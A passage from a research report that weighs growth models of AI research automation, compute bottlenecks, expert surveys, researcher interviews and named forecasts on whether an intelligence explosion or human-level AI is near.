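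The estimate of r depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose research effort triples each year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, r is about 2.1. If it grows only 1.5-fold, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, r is about 0.37. Choosing between these two defensible measurements of past progress is enough to change the projected outcome from an explosion to a slowdown.

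Counting researchers is also a flawed way to measure effort, because they had rapidly growing amounts of compute. If the compute produced much of the progress, the researchers' own return is lower than these figures imply. Extrapolating λ is risky too, because the estimate comes from companies that grew from hundreds of staff to thousands, while the loop might involve millions of AI copies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could hold back an explosion.

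*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that, even without full automation, the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is probably too high, but even that would be only about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

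That suggests the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the threshold depends on r, which the authors set at 1. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough to sustain the loop. The authors also think the gain per point is rising, since newer models help researchers much more than early ones did.

The models so far cover only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two other kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The added feedback can make up for a return to software research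 that is too low by itself, though building chip factories and power plants takes much longer than changing a program.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) identify two hardware feedback loops, one through better chip technology and one through producing more chips. The growth equation leaves out both because it holds the stock of chips fixed.

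### Whether compute holds research back

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, but the growth equation assumes that adding more researchers is enough to speed up progress. If a company has a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a hundred large experiments, most of the researchers may have little to do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is. In their model, σ measures how easily labour can replace research compute, and the condition for acceleration changes completely depending on its value. The last column of this table applies each condition to the case that sped up by 7 percent per doubling.

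| Labour and compute | Condition for acceleration | With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each other easily (σ > 1) | λ > β | Growth speeds up, by 7% per doubling |
| In between (σ = 1) | (labour's share) × λ > β | Growth slows, by 11% per doubling if labour's share is 0.55 |
| Need each other (σ < 1) | β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find | Growth slows, eventually by 29% per doubling |

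Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

To estimate σ, they looked at how much more compute per employee companies bought as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The increase should be large if companies can easily replace labour with compute. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean compute is not a serious bottleneck.

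They then allowed for the growing size of models. Experiments near the scale of the best current model need more compute each year, so they can become more expensive even as compute gets cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so it is very hard to learn how companies respond to changes in that number. The ratio is also doubtful. According to a later Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research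 and development compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

Eth and Davidson's point about efficiency applies here too, since better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This holds if an experiment has to reach a fixed level of performance, but not if it has to use a fixed fraction of the compute that goes into the best model, because better algorithms don't change that fraction.

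The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can predict results in large models. They would have failed to predict much of the transformer's advantage. If AI became much better than people at making such predictions, it could ease the bottleneck without more chips.

An experiment inside an AI company would be more informative than another analysis of the same 27 observations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, the paper also suggests using AI agents as the labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

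### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition for acceleration as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / h

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and deployment, and h is how much the same gain raises the difficulty of further progress. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, but if R is below 1, the effects of each improvement fade.

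For example, suppose a gain could raise a company's later productivity by 8 percent but makes further progress 5 percent harder. R is 1.2 if the company realizes three-quarters of the productivity benefit, but 0.8 if slow human review limits it to half. The company could therefore raise R above 1 by speeding up review, without changing its models.

When the whole benefit gets through and the return to effort is constant, R reduces to λ/β, the return to research. Burtsev's condition is therefore not a separate piece of evidence that an explosion is likely. Its main value is in showing what the usual figures miss:

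- *Speed is a poor guide.* More money or compute can make progress faster while leaving R below 1. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic does not by itself show that R is above 1.
- *The length of a round limits the acceleration.* If R is 1.2 and each round takes six months, an improvement's effect can grow by at most about 44 percent a year.
- *Companies can cross the threshold together.* Suppose each of two similar companies has an R of 0.8 by itself, and each also picks up improvements from the other worth 0.3. The combined R is 1.1.

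Burtsev also considers a fixed limit to what one research paradigm can achieve. As ability approaches the limit, h rises without bound, so R falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. A new scientific idea could move the limit and restart the acceleration. This describes well how self-improvement might surge and stall repeatedly, but the numbers in Burtsev's scenarios are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured R for an AI company.

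### A missing idea

The basic growth equation treats ability as one quantity, so it is open to Tadepalli's objection that no number of weak researchers can replace some strong ones. Ord says the equation describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and modelling an explosion of intelligence is still an open problem. He considers the equation something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, though that depends on AI finding out how.

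Some newer models separate different kinds of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The loop could accelerate on the narrow abilities while the broad ones lag behind, in which case an explosion in AI research would not be enough to reach human level. The paper also describes temporary growth spurts. If AI can improve only the steps that use half of the training compute, then even reducing their compute to zero would only halve the total.

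Tadepalli's model separates the tasks AI can do from those it can't, which makes it the most useful model for systems below human level. But he assumes that the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking towards zero as software improves. If 2 percent of research tasks instead need an ability that tuning can't produce, and no other tasks can replace them, research can never run more than 50 times faster than it would with people alone, and the loop eventually slows down.

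The known-methods and handover readings differ on whether such a 2 percent exists, and a growth model can only take the answer as an input. Burtsev can represent a new idea by moving the limit, but his equations do not determine who finds the idea or how long it takes. To model the handover reading properly, researchers would need to know how often AI systems below human level find ideas that open a new line of progress, and so far they have almost no data on that.

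## What researchers expect

Without that data, people often rely on expert opinion. The best-known surveys mostly cover whether known methods are enough to reach human-level intelligence. None included a question about whether an AI below human level could find a missing idea by itself.

### Whether scaling is enough

Sceptics most often quote a figure from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). The survey covered 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics and a fifth of them students. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

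The majority judged a narrow claim unlikely. The known-methods reading also includes tuning and recombining existing methods, so a researcher who expected tools and longer reasoning to bring language models to human level could still have answered "unlikely". A researcher who expected AI to invent the missing method could also have given that answer.

News reports narrowed the question further. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about scaling up large language models, and Scientific American described it as a question about whether neural networks alone would be enough.

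The 76 percent may also represent fewer people than the full survey would suggest. AAAI let respondents choose their topics, and just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36 percent those for a chapter called *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76 percent represents between about 110 and 200 people, rather than the 361 it would if everyone had answered. Even at the low end, the margin of sampling error is only about 7 percentage points. A bigger worry is that people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer those questions.

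AAAI separately asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques would be needed for human-level reasoning. About 62 percent said at least half, and 25 percent said at least three-quarters. These answers are hard to interpret because an agent that checks its proofs in Lean might be half symbolic by number of components but 1 percent symbolic by amount of computation. Most of those who answered the reasoning questions worked on reasoning or a related area, so they may have valued symbolic methods more than other AI researchers do.

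The phrase "current approaches" has changed its meaning since AAAI's panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Reasoning models were new then, and the phrase now covers agents that work for hours, run code and keep notes. The blog post _AGI, ASI, A*I_ says that when GPT-4 came out, some researchers thought something more was needed, and that reasoning models and tool use followed. Whether those researchers were right depends on whether reasoning models and tool use count as breakthroughs.

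AAAI does not seem to have repeated its survey, and a repeat would be more useful if it named the methods it covered. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), AAAI followed the report with video discussions among experts, starting with AGI. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But people can want that because of job losses or cyberattacks, whatever they expect about human-level AI.

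### An old forecast about methods

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. Respondents could choose several approaches. PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, put the results online. The table compares some of them with what happened next.

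| Approach | Share choosing it | Part in today's language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Little direct part |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Little, though scaffolds also join memory, planning and tools |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Little direct part |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Central |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% | Central |
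| Large datasets | 35.5% | Central |
| A method nobody yet knew | 32.5% | Perhaps the transformer |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Tools such as proof checkers |

Neural networks, faster chips and large datasets, the three main ingredients of language models, came fourth, fifth and sixth, even though AlexNet had just shown what neural networks could do with more data and faster chips. A third of respondents expected an unknown method, and they can fairly claim to have foreseen the transformer. So can those who chose neural networks, since a transformer is a neural network.

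The ranking may still prove more accurate than it looks, because cognitive science or neuroscience could supply the last step. But its record so far is poor, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on AAAI's percentages for symbolic AI, since they are also guesses about what human-level AI will require. The experts who gave the ranking were cautious about dates, with a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050.

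### Whether AI would speed up its own progress

Katja Grace and others at the research group AI Impacts have run the largest surveys of people who publish AI research. For one question, about the intelligence explosion, respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. They then judged how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

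*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer was 41–60 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years and thirty years after it reached "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that it could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for two years was 10 percent. For thirty years, it was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in the later surveys.

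The median respondent thought a feedback loop was about as likely as not, but a sudden explosion was unlikely. These answers are consistent because the argument requires only that progress speed up, and in the growth models of the previous section, progress can speed up and then fade.

The first answer may be less stable than it seems, because a 20-point band can hide a large change. A median that rose from 42 percent to 59 would look unchanged. The question also starts, as Good's argument did, from a world in which AI already does the research. Someone could agree with it completely and still believe that reaching that point will take three more breakthroughs.

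About 2,800 of some 20,000 invited researchers took part in the 2023 survey. Tom Dietterich, the critic of AM's methods and a former president of AAAI, declined, objecting that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people worried about existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how seriously the field takes an intelligence explosion. Dietterich later sat on the panel behind AAAI's report, so the two surveys may well have drawn on rather different groups of researchers.

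### Interviews about automating AI research

Interviews reach far fewer people than surveys do, but they bring out the reasons for people's views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Two earlier interview studies had eight and five participants.

Field and colleagues asked researchers whether there was already a fairly clear path to AI that contributes meaningfully to building the most advanced models. Those at the leading companies mostly thought so and expected incremental advances to be enough. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

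Researchers were divided on whether AI research could be automated. One professor described automated research as a "humongous search" through training settings, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student disagreed, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which idea will shift a paradigm. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones, which is an example of the evaluation problem.

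At most two participants rejected recursive improvement outright, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Participants mentioned compute as a constraint most often, in 11 interviews, and data in five.

Both groups offered explanations for the disagreement. Company researchers said that, from inside the companies, they had watched one objection after another fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics added that the companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to take jobs there. All of these explanations are plausible, but seven current company researchers and nine academics are too few to show which matters most. Ten of the 25 participants also came through personal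 contacts and recommendations.

A year later, the most useful answers are those about what would change participants' minds. One participant suggested watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, then perhaps five doublings away. METR's November 2026 figure was 27 hours, which covers more than four of those doublings, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Others wanted to see AI train a model by itself or discover a new algorithm. AI has since discovered new algorithms, including a rule for reinforcement learning. Participants who named these milestones sincerely should now be less sceptical that AI can automate the execution of research, but the milestones are much weaker tests of whether it can choose what to research.

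In July 2026, 1,171 company employees went further in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". These employees can see unreleased models, but they also gain if their employers look successful. However, they were asking the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of this work, so promotion seems an unlikely motive.

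Concern about the scenario extends beyond companies. In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought together OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. But signing or co-authoring a document doesn't show how likely a person thinks an explosion is, because someone who gives it a 5 percent chance might sign as readily as someone who gives it a 90 percent chance.

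### Forecasts by named people

By the definition used in this report, AI has probably not reached human-level intelligence yet, since even GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real office tasks. Some people think it already has. After OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both have a commercial interest in the claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI.

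Google DeepMind's founders are more careful. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The small gap between their dates may partly reflect different definitions, since Legg's term suggests a lower bar.

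| Person | Date of statement | View | Does it assume a new idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | AGI could come as early as 2026 | Apparently not; he extrapolated from the pace of progress |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI is here | No |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Not stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Probably in part |
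| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | February 2025 | Scaling up language models alone will not reach human level | Yes: learned world models |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | 2026 | Hybrids are probably necessary but not sufficient | Yes |
| Richard Sutton, Oak Lab | October 2026 | Language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence | Yes: constant learning from experience |
| Steven Byrnes, AI safety researcher | December 2026 | AGI will come from an undiscovered brain-like algorithm | Yes |

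The entry for Hassabis is based on an undated remark in the same blog post that about half of DeepMind's effort goes into scaling, which suggests he is not counting on scaling alone. Legg's forecast covers AGI by any route, but its deadline is about thirteen months away, which limits the possible routes. A new idea could arrive in time if developers could add it to existing models, as they might with continual learning. A replacement for the transformer would have to spread much faster than the transformer did, since nearly three years passed between the transformer paper and GPT-3.

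Fortune (2025) quotes a forecast by Amodei whose date has almost arrived. The forecast has come true by Brockman's standard but not by a stricter one, though Amodei committed to little by saying "could". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the meaning of "AGI" has shifted since it was a technical term, so whether a forecast is right can depend on which year's meaning we use.

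LeCun's claim, also from Fortune, is even harder to judge. It has no deadline, and developers no longer rely on "just scaling up" language models. If a language model trained with reinforcement learning and equipped with tools reached human level next year, LeCun could fairly say he had not ruled that out.

The sceptics also disagree about what is missing. Marcus and Sutton disagree about symbolic machinery, and LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told *Nature* that the argument is a distraction and that she will use whatever makes her robots better. Marcus, Sutton and LeCun could all have been part of AAAI's 76 percent, so the majority is not evidence for any particular new idea.
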